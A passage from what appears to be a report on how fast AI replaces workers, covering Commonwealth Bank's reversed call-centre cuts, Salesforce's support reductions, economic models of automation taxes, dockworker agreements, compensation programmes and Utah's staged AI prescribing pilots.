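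Staff told the union that calls were in fact rising. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank wouldn't disclose its call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. In August, days before the next hearing, the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 workers choose to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

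The phrase "not redundant" matters in Australian law. Under the Fair Work Act, a dismissal is a genuine redundancy only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has consulted as its agreement requires, and could not reasonably have moved the worker to another job. Overtime on the same phone lines weakens an employer's claim that the work has gone. A dismissed worker can bring an unfair dismissal claim, and the Fair Work Commission can order the employer to reinstate them. The Commission never had to rule on the 45 jobs, but the possibility of a ruling gave the union leverage that Klarna's agents lacked.

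The bank was also under political pressure. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the reversal coincided with a government roundtable on economic reform, where unions were pushing for a review of AI rules. The bank's chief executive had a seat at the roundtable.

Waiting would have cost the bank very little. It had about 2,400 contact-centre staff. If only 10% of them left each year, 45 would have gone in about ten weeks without any layoffs, and by then the bank would have learned whether calls were falling. The voice bot could have stayed on throughout. A firm can deploy a voice bot at full speed and still hold back layoffs until the workload has dropped and stayed down. That isn't possible with a driverless truck, which needs no driver from the day it starts running.

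The reversal protected those 45 people but didn't slow the bank's other cuts. By September 2026, the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank that year, many of them in technology (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). The bank describes the latest changes as structural and operational, and says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles. Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce* (2026) offers staff whose jobs are changing a voluntary four-week trial in a vacant role, with coaching. The trial helps staff who have a vacancy to move into, but the bank decides how many vacancies there are.

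Other Australian banks have cut far more. In November 2026 the heads of the four largest faced two days of questions in parliament about AI and offshoring. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that ANZ had shed 3,500 staff in a year. National Australia Bank had announced 1,500 cuts before Christmas, then put them off until late January. A parliamentary committee can embarrass a bank into delaying cuts, but it can't restore the jobs. The committee's chair, Ed Husic, wondered whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopted AI without thinking through the consequences.

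### Salesforce, its own first customer

Salesforce sells customer-management software and Agentforce, a system for building AI agents. It put an Agentforce agent on its own help website, and the agent had handled 500,000 conversations by April 2025 and more than a million by July, according to Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025). Around the start of September, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the support staff had gone from 9,000 to 5,000. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes Benioff as saying that the AI had handled about 1.5 million conversations and people had handled about as many.

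Handling half of the conversations may not have meant doing half of the work. If the 1.5 million human conversations took place over about eight months, each member of the support staff started only one or two a day. They must have spent most of their time on something else, presumably long technical cases, which are what a new AI agent is worst at. Salesforce also had a second reason for the cut. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* includes a company statement that support cases had declined, so it no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers.

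The headline of 4,000 layoffs was probably wrong. Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of the software, pointed out that Benioff called the change a "rebalance" and said many people had moved to sales and other departments. Salesforce later wrote that it had redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers and given them time in working hours to retrain. If that means 900 people, and another 15% of the original 9,000 quit during the year, those two groups account for about 2,250 of the 4,000. The rest would have to be layoffs, expired contracts or transfers that the company counts separately.

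Salesforce reported that after a year the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of customers' questions, with customers about as satisfied as they were with human staff. In the other 960,000 or so conversations, the customer still had a problem at the end or needed help from somebody else. The company hasn't moved back towards its old staffing, and it still says it is shifting staff from answering questions to contacting customers before things break.

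These figures are hard to judge without knowing how Salesforce counts a resolution, and Salesforce benefits if they look good. Prospective buyers of Agentforce want to hear that Salesforce replaced its own staff with it. That gave Benioff a reason to announce the cut loudly, and would make a public return to 9,000 staff very damaging. Few outsiders could have forced a return, since Salesforce can dismiss most of its American employees at will, and businesses that run on its software can't easily switch suppliers if support gets worse.

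### A rollout that replaced nobody

The best evidence on AI in customer service comes from a company that gave it to agents as an assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,179 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses. During each conversation, the software, built on an early OpenAI model, suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

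The firm introduced the tool in stages, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021, because it could train only a limited number of people at a time. The economists could therefore compare agents who had the tool with similar agents who were still waiting for it, and check how each group had performed beforehand. This is much better than comparing a company's averages before and after a launch, but not as clean as the Swedish mammography trial, because the firm didn't choose at random who went first.

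Agents with the tool resolved 14% more issues per hour (15% in the version published in 2025). They spent less time on each chat and handled more chats at once. Novices and low-skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Customers were also more polite and less likely to ask for a manager.

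The economists think the software learned what the best agents typed and suggested it to beginners. During outages, agents who had used the tool for a while still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had learned some of the skill themselves. But the top agents, whose conversations had trained the software, got little help from it and weren't paid for their contribution. If a company sets bonuses by ranking agents against each other, a tool that helps beginners can reduce the best agents' pay.

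When AI assists human agents, the workers who were worst off share in the gain, because they become more valuable to any employer who provides the tool. When a bot answers customers alone, the firm uses the same knowledge to save on wages. Beginners lose their jobs first because they handle the simple questions, and the remaining workers get a steady stream of angry customers and hard cases. Customers may get equally good service either way, but the firm keeps the saved wages unless competition forces it to lower prices.

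Assisting agents can also lead to replacing them. If 100 agents become 14% more productive and the number of questions doesn't change, 88 can do the work. The study follows individual agents, so it doesn't show whether the firm later hired fewer of them. A firm can also start with assistance and have people correct the software's suggestions until it trusts the software to send them unaided, much as Aurora kept an operator aboard while it tested a route.

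High turnover makes it easier for contact centres to cut jobs without layoffs. Estimates cited by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond put turnover at about 60% a year, nearly six times the rate among long-haul truck drivers. At that rate, a firm that stopped hiring would lose 12% of its agents in about two months and two-thirds in 14 months. A company could therefore hand two-thirds of its chats to software, as Klarna did, without laying anyone off if it took a little over a year. In practice it would take longer, because people quit less when other call centres have also stopped hiring. Relying on attrition also hurts the people who would have been hired.

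### Whether the customer's problem went away

Companies report three measures of a bot's success, and each can look good while service gets worse. The containment rate is the share of conversations that never reach a person, which includes customers who hang up in frustration. The resolution rate is a better measure if it is based on what happened next, such as whether the customer came back within a week, but firms define it as they like. Satisfaction scores depend on which customers answer the survey.

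A randomised test would settle most of this, and it would be easier to run in customer service than in the other two fields. Klarna was handling about 3.5 million chats a month in early 2024, or 115,000 a day. To detect a rise in repeat contacts from 20% to 21%, it would need about 51,000 chats, split at random between human agents and the AI assistant. That is less than half a day's traffic, so a company of Klarna's size has enough data to run the test before cutting staff, though it would have to wait a few weeks to see which customers returned.

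There is little independent evidence on how well agents work alone, and it goes out of date quickly. In May 2025, about four months before Benioff described the support cut, Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce published *CRMArena-Pro*, a set of simulated sales and service tasks. Leading agents completed about 58% of the tasks that needed a single exchange and 35% of those where the agent had to ask follow-up questions. Models have improved greatly since, so those scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do in late 2026, but they are relevant to what Salesforce could have known when it stopped filling vacancies.

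Customers have been less impressed than the companies. Qualtrics, which sells survey software, asked more than 20,000 consumers in 2025, and nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said it had brought them no benefit. CBA, by contrast, credits its AI messaging with cutting call-centre waits by 40%, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Both can be true, because answering simple questions with AI shortens the queue for human agents, but customers with unusual problems have to get past the bot first.

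Most firms have moved more slowly than Klarna or Salesforce. Gartner, a research firm, reported in late 2025 that only 20% of customer-service leaders had cut staff because of AI. Earlier that year it had predicted that half of the organisations planning large cuts would abandon those plans by 2027. But Gartner sells advice on the subject, and AI agents have become much better since it made that forecast. Rehiring so far looks limited, with firms putting people back on difficult cases and leaving the rest to the bot.

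### Rules that act on pace from outside

Several laws make it more expensive to remove people too soon.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's customer-service law (2025) | Large firms and suppliers of basic services must provide a person on request and answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average | Firms have until late December 2026 to comply |
| EU directive on financial services sold at a distance (2023) | A customer using a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a person before signing | Applies since June 2026 |
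| Keep Call Centers in America Act (2025) | 120 days' notice before moving a call centre abroad; disclosure of AI use; transfer to a person in the US on request | A bill before Congress |
| Australia's Fair Work Act | Consultation over major workplace changes, under the agreement or award that covers the staff | In force |

A right to reach a human ties a firm's minimum staffing to how many customers ask for one. The firm can cut staff if its bot works well enough that few customers ask, but has to hire if the bot works badly and the queue grows. Spain's time limit makes the right worth having, because without it a firm could promise a person and leave the customer waiting for an hour. The limit would also have exposed CBA's mistake early, since slow answers are the first sign of rising calls and fewer staff. The rule works without regulating when a firm starts using a bot.

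According to Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), the bank's chatbot already lets customers connect to a person. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it needs to cut costs.

The American bill comes from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, and Jim Justice, a Republican from West Virginia. A company that moved a call centre abroad without notifying the Labor Department would face fines, and any company that made such a move would go on a public list and lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans for up to five years. As introduced, the bill has no such penalty for replacing a call centre with software. The Labor Department would only have to report on the jobs lost that way. An employer deciding between moving a call centre abroad and replacing it with software would therefore have a new reason to choose software, which the unions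 supporting the bill surely don't want. But the right to ask for a person in the United States would preserve some American jobs. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Consultation in Australia slows job cuts but doesn't give workers a veto. The duty to consult generally begins only once management has made a definite decision, by which time the savings are already budgeted. CBA told HRD in July 2025 that it was consulting on the affected roles (*CBA makes workforce changes amid AI rollout*). Consultation alone didn't save those roles, but a dispute that could have put the bank's call volumes before a tribunal did.

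The union has since asked for more in negotiations for a new agreement at the bank. The Finance Sector Union's *Commonwealth Bank* lists claims for consultation before any definite decision, six months of redeployment and retraining, and a right to take any dispute under the agreement to the Commission. The union also wants no forced redundancies as a result of AI. Under that last claim, the bank could install whatever it liked but could cut jobs only as fast as people left, volunteered or moved. Talks were continuing in September 2026.

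Cbus, an Australian pension fund and a smaller employer, has already agreed to part of this. Its agreement defines AI, requires the fund to consult staff on changes caused by AI, and adds five days of consultation when a role is affected, according to Finance Sector Union's *A gold standard*. Five days is too short to learn whether a bot works. The definition may be more valuable, because an employer can no longer avoid the clause by calling the change a restructure.

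### The agents in Manila

Australian bank staff could at least go to a tribunal. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office services, and most are employed by contractors serving overseas clients. When a client's bot takes over their work, the client buys fewer hours from the contractor. The client itself dismisses nobody, and no consultation duty in its own country applies to the contractor's staff.

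Philippine law requires an employer who installs labour-saving devices to give a month's notice and pay at least a month's wages for each year of service. But the contractor didn't install the device, and if it says it is cutting staff to prevent losses, the minimum falls to half a month's pay per year of service. It may also keep people on its books without pay for up to six months while it looks for another client.

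Unions in richer countries are poor allies for offshore customer service workers, because the jobs they want to keep at home are often the ones these workers do. The Finance Sector Union's claims at CBA include an end to offshoring, and the American bill would steer customers away from foreign agents. Offshore workers are also numerous, change employer often and have no vote where the client is based, so nobody in a dispute over how fast to deploy AI has to win their support. Olson's account of who organises helps to explain this.

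The agents' losses would matter a great deal in a calculation that included them. An agent in Manila earns about $6,000 a year, a tenth of the American truck driver's $60,000. With the British Treasury's exponent of 1.3, a dollar the agent loses counts about 20 times as much as a dollar the driver loses, so losing a year's pay would weigh as heavily for the agent as losing $120,000 would for the driver. Governments almost never apply such weights across borders. A calculation is more likely to include Klarna's customers, with their 41 cents a year, than the agents.

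Clients could help by writing protections for workers into their contracts. A client that plans to automate could promise its contractor several months' notice and a minimum payment for each person whose work ends. It could also start with a tool like the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, which made the mostly Filipino agents faster and their written English more fluent. These steps would cost little compared with the wages saved. Salesforce did something similar for its own employees, including support engineers in India who moved to a team that handles contract renewals.

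## Slowing adoption or paying the workers: economic models and dock agreements

A company with a working chatbot or driverless truck can introduce it slowly and let attrition shrink the workforce, or introduce it quickly and pay the people it lays off. Economists who have modelled this choice generally prefer payment, but they recommend slowing adoption for a time because they doubt that governments can identify the right people to pay and raise the money. American dockworkers have tried both approaches, and in each case the union and the employers had to agree on a price.

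### Workers who change jobs slowly

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the economy as a set of islands, each representing one kind of job. A new technology can do the work on some islands, and its cost falls every year. Wages on those islands fall with it, because nobody will pay a worker more than the machine costs. Wages elsewhere rise, but only a small share of workers manage to move there each year. Everyone gains in the long run, so the harm falls on workers who have not yet moved.

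To estimate how many workers recover their pay by changing jobs, Lehr and Restrepo used American data on routine jobs, such as clerical, sales and production work. People who held these jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The model can reproduce a loss that large only if about 2.7% of the affected workers move each year to jobs that restore their pay. Even if a new generation replaced another 2% a year, half would still be affected after 15 years. About 10.5% of long-haul truck drivers leave the occupation each year, but many of them may move to jobs that pay no more.

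The government in this model can tax the technology but can't identify the workers it displaced. For each group of affected workers, the best tax is roughly:

tax rate = (the group's total pay ÷ spending on the machines) × (extra value of a dollar to the group) × (percentage fall in the group's wage when use of the machines rises by 1%)

Suppose the affected workers still earn, in total, three times what firms spend on the machines, a dollar is worth 10% more to them than to the average person, and 1% more machines cuts their wage by 0.2%. The tax is then 3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 6%. The full formula adds a similar term for the workers who gain. As people leave the affected jobs, total pay in those jobs shrinks, and the tax falls to zero once nobody is left in them.

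For the automation of routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo's formula gives a starting tax of 7–16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. Without a tax, the affected workers are 1–3% worse off over their lifetimes and everyone else is 8% better off. The tax makes the affected workers 2–4 percentage points better off and reduces everyone else's gain by 1–2 points. If workers can save, the best policy blocks the machines entirely for about five years. This is like announcing a technology now and promising not to deploy it until year six.

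That five-year wait gives up little in the model because the machines start out barely cheaper than workers. If driverless trucks cut the total cost of running a truck by 45%, as the transport department's researchers assumed, they would start with a much larger advantage, and waiting five years to deploy them would give up far more.

Lehr and Restrepo also found that slowing technical progress is a poor substitute for a tax on automation. Halving the pace of progress would have lowered welfare by 0.42%, even with no tax in place. A small tax discourages only the least useful machines and raises revenue the government can hand out, whereas slower progress makes every machine more expensive and raises nothing. Similarly, a regulator who holds up all permits for a year blocks the best uses along with the marginal ones and raises no money for workers who lose their jobs.

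### Workers who cannot borrow

Those gains come at the expense of workers who would have benefited from faster automation. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient even if the government doesn't care about equality. A displaced worker's income falls, then partly recovers as they find a new occupation. They would like to borrow against that later income, but banks rarely lend to people who have just lost a job.

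Suppose that cancelling the last machine a firm planned to buy would leave $100 more to share out this year and $105 less next year. At a 5% interest rate, the firm and a worker with savings would be indifferent between buying the machine and cancelling it. But a displaced worker willing to borrow at 20% would be much better off with some of that money now. Slowing automation therefore acts as a substitute for a loan the worker can't get. The argument requires that workers can neither change occupation at once nor borrow freely. If they could change at once, they would have no temporary gap in income, and if they could borrow freely, they could cover it themselves.

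Beraja and Zorzi fitted a detailed version of the model to the American economy since 1980. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level, and the best policy extends that to 22. The tax that achieves this starts at about 5%, rises to around 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, but they had estimated 4% in their draft (Beraja and Zorzi 2022), so the direction of the result is easier to trust than its size.

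The paper also calculates that the government would have to pay the average automated worker $19,116 directly to match what the tax does for them. Beraja and Zorzi put the total at about $1.1 trillion, some 40 times the long-run value of the 2022 budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. The total is that large because the model treats more than half of a workforce of 107 million as automated. The same payment to all 528,000 long-haul truck drivers would cost about $10 billion. Slowing the adoption of automated trucks to save that amount would make little sense when the freight savings are worth around $30 billion a year or more.

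Beraja and Zorzi expect their argument to be weaker for AI that works with language, because it tends to affect skilled, better-paid people who can borrow. The argument is weak for radiologists earning $571,000 a year. But call-centre agents also work with language, and an agent earning $43,000 in the United States or $6,000 in Manila can probably borrow very little.

### Workers too old to retrain

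In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and can't switch later. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government sees what people earn but not what kind of work they do or how many hours they work.

The government can give clerks only limited support because a software engineer could earn a clerk's income in a few hours a week. If it topped up every income at that level, some engineers might cut their hours and collect the money. A tax on robots makes this less attractive by narrowing the gap in hourly pay, so the government can give clerks more. The best tax falls to zero once robots do all the routine work, because there are then no routine wages to support.

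In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then stays at zero, because everybody who chose a routine job before 2018 has retired. A permanent tax would give young people less reason to learn other work. Average welfare rises by 0.21%. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2%, while non-routine workers of the same age lose up to a similar amount. If robots get cheaper as fast as computers did, the tax is slightly higher in the first decade, at 5.7%, and almost nothing afterwards.

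Rebelo and colleagues acknowledge that their plan is best only if everyone believes the government will stick to it. In every later decade, the government would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of the day. Young people who expected that would have less reason to avoid routine work.

### How much weight the models can bear

The three sets of economists agree on a modest tax that fades, but their results are not independent. Lehr and Restrepo calibrated their model to the same estimates of American wages as Beraja and Zorzi, and all three groups studied a wave of automation that took decades. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, Arnaud Costinot and a co-author used a different method and arrived at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

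A tax of this size would barely slow the adoption of driverless trucks. Ten per cent of $100,000 worth of self-driving equipment is $10,000. A truck that runs day and night does the work of a little over two drivers, who together earn about $135,000 a year, so the saved wages would cover the tax in about a month. Slowing adoption substantially would take a stronger measure than these models support.

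Newer papers find further reasons to tax AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider manual jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the fact that laid-off workers spend less. If ten firms share a market, a firm that automates loses only a tenth of the sales its layoffs destroy, and the best tax charges it for the other nine-tenths. The government could return the revenue to the firms in equal sums, which would restore their profits but give the displaced workers nothing. Giving the money to the workers is more natural, though generous support may weaken their incentive to retrain.

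### When the machine also saves lives

None of the three models includes deaths. A machine that prevents deaths has a benefit that its owner doesn't fully collect, and the best tax on it falls by the value of that benefit. Trucks are an example of how much this could matter.

If each driverless truck did the work of a little over two drivers, about 235,000 trucks could do the work of all long-haul drivers. Preventing 155 deaths a year, valued at $14.2 million each, would be worth about $9,400 per truck per year, and preventing 670 would be worth about $40,000. Each truck would replace about $135,000 a year in driver pay, which is roughly the most a carrier would spend on the technology, so the 7–16% tax in *Optimal Gradualism* would come to at most $9,500–$21,600 per truck per year. At the low estimate of deaths prevented, the safety benefit would roughly cancel the smaller tax and offset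 nearly half of the larger one. At the high estimate, the benefit would exceed even the larger tax, so the government should subsidise the trucks.

Owners receive part of the safety benefit through cheaper insurance and fewer lawsuits, and only the remainder should reduce the tax. Trucks that turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers would justify a higher tax or a ban. The sum also leaves out any benefit from trucks improving with use. Lehr and Restrepo point out that if using a technology improves it, their tax applies in addition to whatever subsidy that improvement would justify. Kalra and Groves assumed that automated vehicles improve in this way.

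A government can repay a displaced driver's lost wages years later, with interest, but it can do nothing for a motorist who died while adoption was delayed.

### The West Coast docks in 1960

In the 1950s, longshoremen on the American Pacific coast controlled much of the work of loading ships. Their rules limited the weight of each sling load, required gangs to handle the same cargo more than once and set the size of each gang. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), could slow new machinery port by port. Its president, Harry Bridges, expected to lose that fight eventually, so he decided to give up the rules while employers would still pay for that.

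The result was the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the union and the employers' association signed on 18 October. It left employers "freed of restrictions on the introduction of labor-saving devices", in words quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from a fund set up in 1959, the total came to $29 million.

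The money bought two main protections:

- Retirement: a man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension at 65, or could take it as monthly payments from 62.
- Work: employers promised no layoffs of fully registered men and guaranteed them 35 hours' pay a week if machinery reduced their work. The guarantee did not cover a slump in trade.

Shippers and the industry saved about $200 million over the life of the contract, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, so the workers' fund cost about a seventh of those savings. Trade grew so fast that employers never had to pay the weekly guarantee. In 1966 the union and employers distributed the unused money, about $1,200 a man.

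Not all of the early savings came from machines. The union had sold its right to resist machinery, but employers were reluctant to buy machines. According to Air Freight News, the union complained that employers were simply making longshoremen work harder, and in 1963 it demanded that they supply forklifts and other equipment. Containers later cut the time some ships spent in port from a week to a day. They also eliminated thousands of union jobs, while the remaining workers' pay rose dramatically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*.

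The bargain left out anyone without full registration. The ILWU sorted longshoremen into classes. According to the encyclopaedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, the partly registered "B" men got work only when the "A" list ran out and could not claim the new benefits. Casual workers had even less. The job guarantee covered the existing workforce, as Labor Arts notes, so it did nothing for young people who would otherwise have found work on the docks. B men won a weekly pay guarantee only after a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972, and it was half the A men's.

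Disputes over automation continued after the union sold its work rules. In 2019 the union fought a permit for automated equipment at a Los Angeles terminal. In response, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited the 1960 agreement and later contracts as proof that both sides had long accepted new technology.

### The East Coast docks in 2024 and 2025

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which wanted to keep the machines out. Its previous contract banned fully automated equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". In 2024 its president, Harold Daggett, demanded a ban on semi-automated equipment too. About 45,000 members struck on 1 October and closed ports that handle roughly half of the country's container trade. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years,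 taking the top basic rate from $39 an hour to $63.

The two sides put off the issue of automation until January 2025, when they reached a compromise. Union members approved it the next month by almost 99%, and it runs until the end of September 2030. It keeps the ban on full automation. Terminals may bring in semi-automated cranes, which a person supervises and partly controls, but they must also add union workers, reportedly at least one for each extra crane.

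That condition works like a tax on cranes. At $63 an hour, a full-time worker costs about $126,000 a year before overtime and benefits. Unlike the taxes in the three models, this one doesn't shrink as older workers retire. A terminal that buys a crane in 2029 must staff it even if nobody lost a job to it.

The 1960 agreement protected the people already working on the docks, while the 2025 contract protects the positions. Protecting people gets cheaper each year as they retire, and it lets productivity rise in the meantime, but it leaves the union smaller. Protecting positions keeps the union large and gives young people a way in, but shippers pay for that as long as the rule lasts. Lehr and Restrepo's reasoning clearly favours the 1960 approach, though a union official who also has to win the next contract may reasonably prefer the 2025 one.

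Employers paid because both unions could shut the ports. Most long-haul truck drivers have no union that could close a motorway, and call-centre agents have even less power. Compensation for these workers would probably have to come from the state.

### What public compensation has achieved

Trade Adjustment Assistance has been the largest American attempt to compensate workers who lose their jobs to imports. Congress created it in 1962, and it has offered retraining, longer unemployment benefits and, for older workers, wage insurance. The government first had to certify that trade had caused the layoffs, and the programme never covered most of the losses. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of earnings workers lost to trade, payments from the programme rose by less than one cent. All government transfers together rose by about ten cents.

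Studies of the workers who did get help have reached different results. In 2012 Peter Schochet and colleagues at Mathematica, a research firm, compared participants with similar laid-off workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Four years later, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less, and the researchers estimated a net loss to society of roughly $54,000 per participant. The participants had spent much of that time in classrooms, then looked for work during the worst recession in decades. They may also have come from harder-hit factories and towns than the comparison group.

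*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) uses a better comparison. Applications went to officials almost at random, and some officials were stricter than others. Workers whose cases went to lenient officials were therefore similar to those whose cases went to strict ones, but more of them got help. Those who got it lost about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. This study deserves more weight than Mathematica's because its design addresses that study's main weakness, but it measures the effect only on workers whose approval depended on which official they got.

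Wage insurance replaces part of the pay people lose when they move to a lower-paid job. The American scheme paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

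A Canadian experiment in the 1990s was less encouraging. Researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost pay for up to two years if they took a full-time job within about six months. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points, and the effect soon faded.

Wage insurance also replaces only a small part of lost pay. For a truck driver who loses $64,000 to $169,000 after a layoff, $10,000 covers 6–16% of the loss.

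### Promises that arrive late

Workers have good reason to distrust an offer of compensation after the rollout. Economists' compensation test never required the winners to pay, and workers have little bargaining power once the machines are running. Congress can also withdraw support later. In July 2022 it let the authority to admit new workers to Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, so people laid off after that could not enrol. A delay doesn't depend on a later vote or an application. Drivers who can't rely on compensation may sensibly prefer a slower rollout, even if the compensation would have been worth more.

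But delay is an expensive way to help them. Holding back driverless trucks for a year would forgo at least $5 million in freight savings for each layoff avoided, and would mean one more road death for every 9 to 37 layoffs avoided. Replacing all the pay that drivers would lose in the fast path's 55,000 layoffs would have a one-time cost of $3.5 billion to $9.3 billion. At $700,000 per layoff, the highest estimate of the full cost, the total would be about $39 billion, or roughly a year's freight savings.

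The Pacific employers dealt with the problem of trust by paying into the fund before the men needed it. A levy on driverless miles could do the same. At five cents a mile, it would take less than 3% of the revenue Aurora expects from each truck. By the time layoffs began on the fast path, the levy would have collected around $6 billion. Regulators could make a growing fund one of the gates, so that a company that hadn't paid couldn't add trucks. The threat of delay would give drivers some of the leverage the dockworkers had, without making motorists wait.

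Congress would still have to protect the money from later budgets and decide who qualifies. Requiring proof that a particular truck replaced a particular driver would repeat the mistake of Trade Adjustment Assistance. It would be simpler to pay every long-haul driver with a few years' service who is laid off during the rollout, though this would waste some money on people who would have lost their jobs anyway. Self-employed drivers could easily be left out, as the B men were on the docks, because nobody formally lays them off.

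## Staged release of AI agents

A regulator can stop a trucking company from adding vehicles until it meets some condition, because trucks are slow to build and easy to count. An AI agent is software, so its maker can supply it to millions of people on the same day. Companies and officials still release many agents in steps, but the factors that decide when the next step happens vary widely, from whether doctors agree with the software to how much a subscription costs.

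### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Since October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a first prescription for acne from an AI system without seeing a doctor. Nolla Health, the company offering it, charges from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system works from photographs of the face and other patient data, and it can choose only among approved creams and gels. Utah allowed this through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a rule for one company for 12 months and study what happens. Under the office's agreement with Nolla, the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

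Doctors check less as Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions grows. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the steps differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology, on Nolla | The state office, on pilots of this type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients; a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two doctors independently approve every prescription |
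| 2 | 500 patients; the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily | Doctors review decisions weekly |
| 3 | Doctors review a weekly sample | Monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions |

According to the state office, a company can apply to leave the first stage only if doctors agreed with the system in at least 95% of cases and it missed no "hard stop". A hard stop is a rule that makes the system turn a patient away, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. A company that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve everything.

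Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, which leaves little margin above the pass mark. If the true rate is 96% and the state judged the system on 100 cases, it would fail by chance about one time in five. A system with a true rate of 93% would pass nearly three times in ten. The state office mentions "hundreds of cases", and a larger sample would make both errors less likely.

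Agreement with doctors also can't show that the system is better than a doctor, and it misses any error that doctors share. If none of 600 patients had a serious reaction, that would show only that such reactions affect fewer than about one patient in 200. That may be enough for acne cream, but the office says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, only renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it heard of the agreement only after the state had signed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that sees proposals in advance. The state has also tightened one of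 the requirements Doctronic must meet to move to the next stage. At first, the company could apply after 250 renewals in total, so renewing only blood-pressure pills might have let it move on with antidepressants too. Now it needs 250 renewals for each group of medicines.

About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had left most measures of benefit for later phases. Checking for harm first is sensible, but if a pilot stops at an early safety check, nobody will know what benefits the patients lost.

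Utah can waive only its own rules, and the state office says its agreements do not affect federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the FDA might still have to decide whether Nolla's system is a medical device.

### Price, misuse filters and government access

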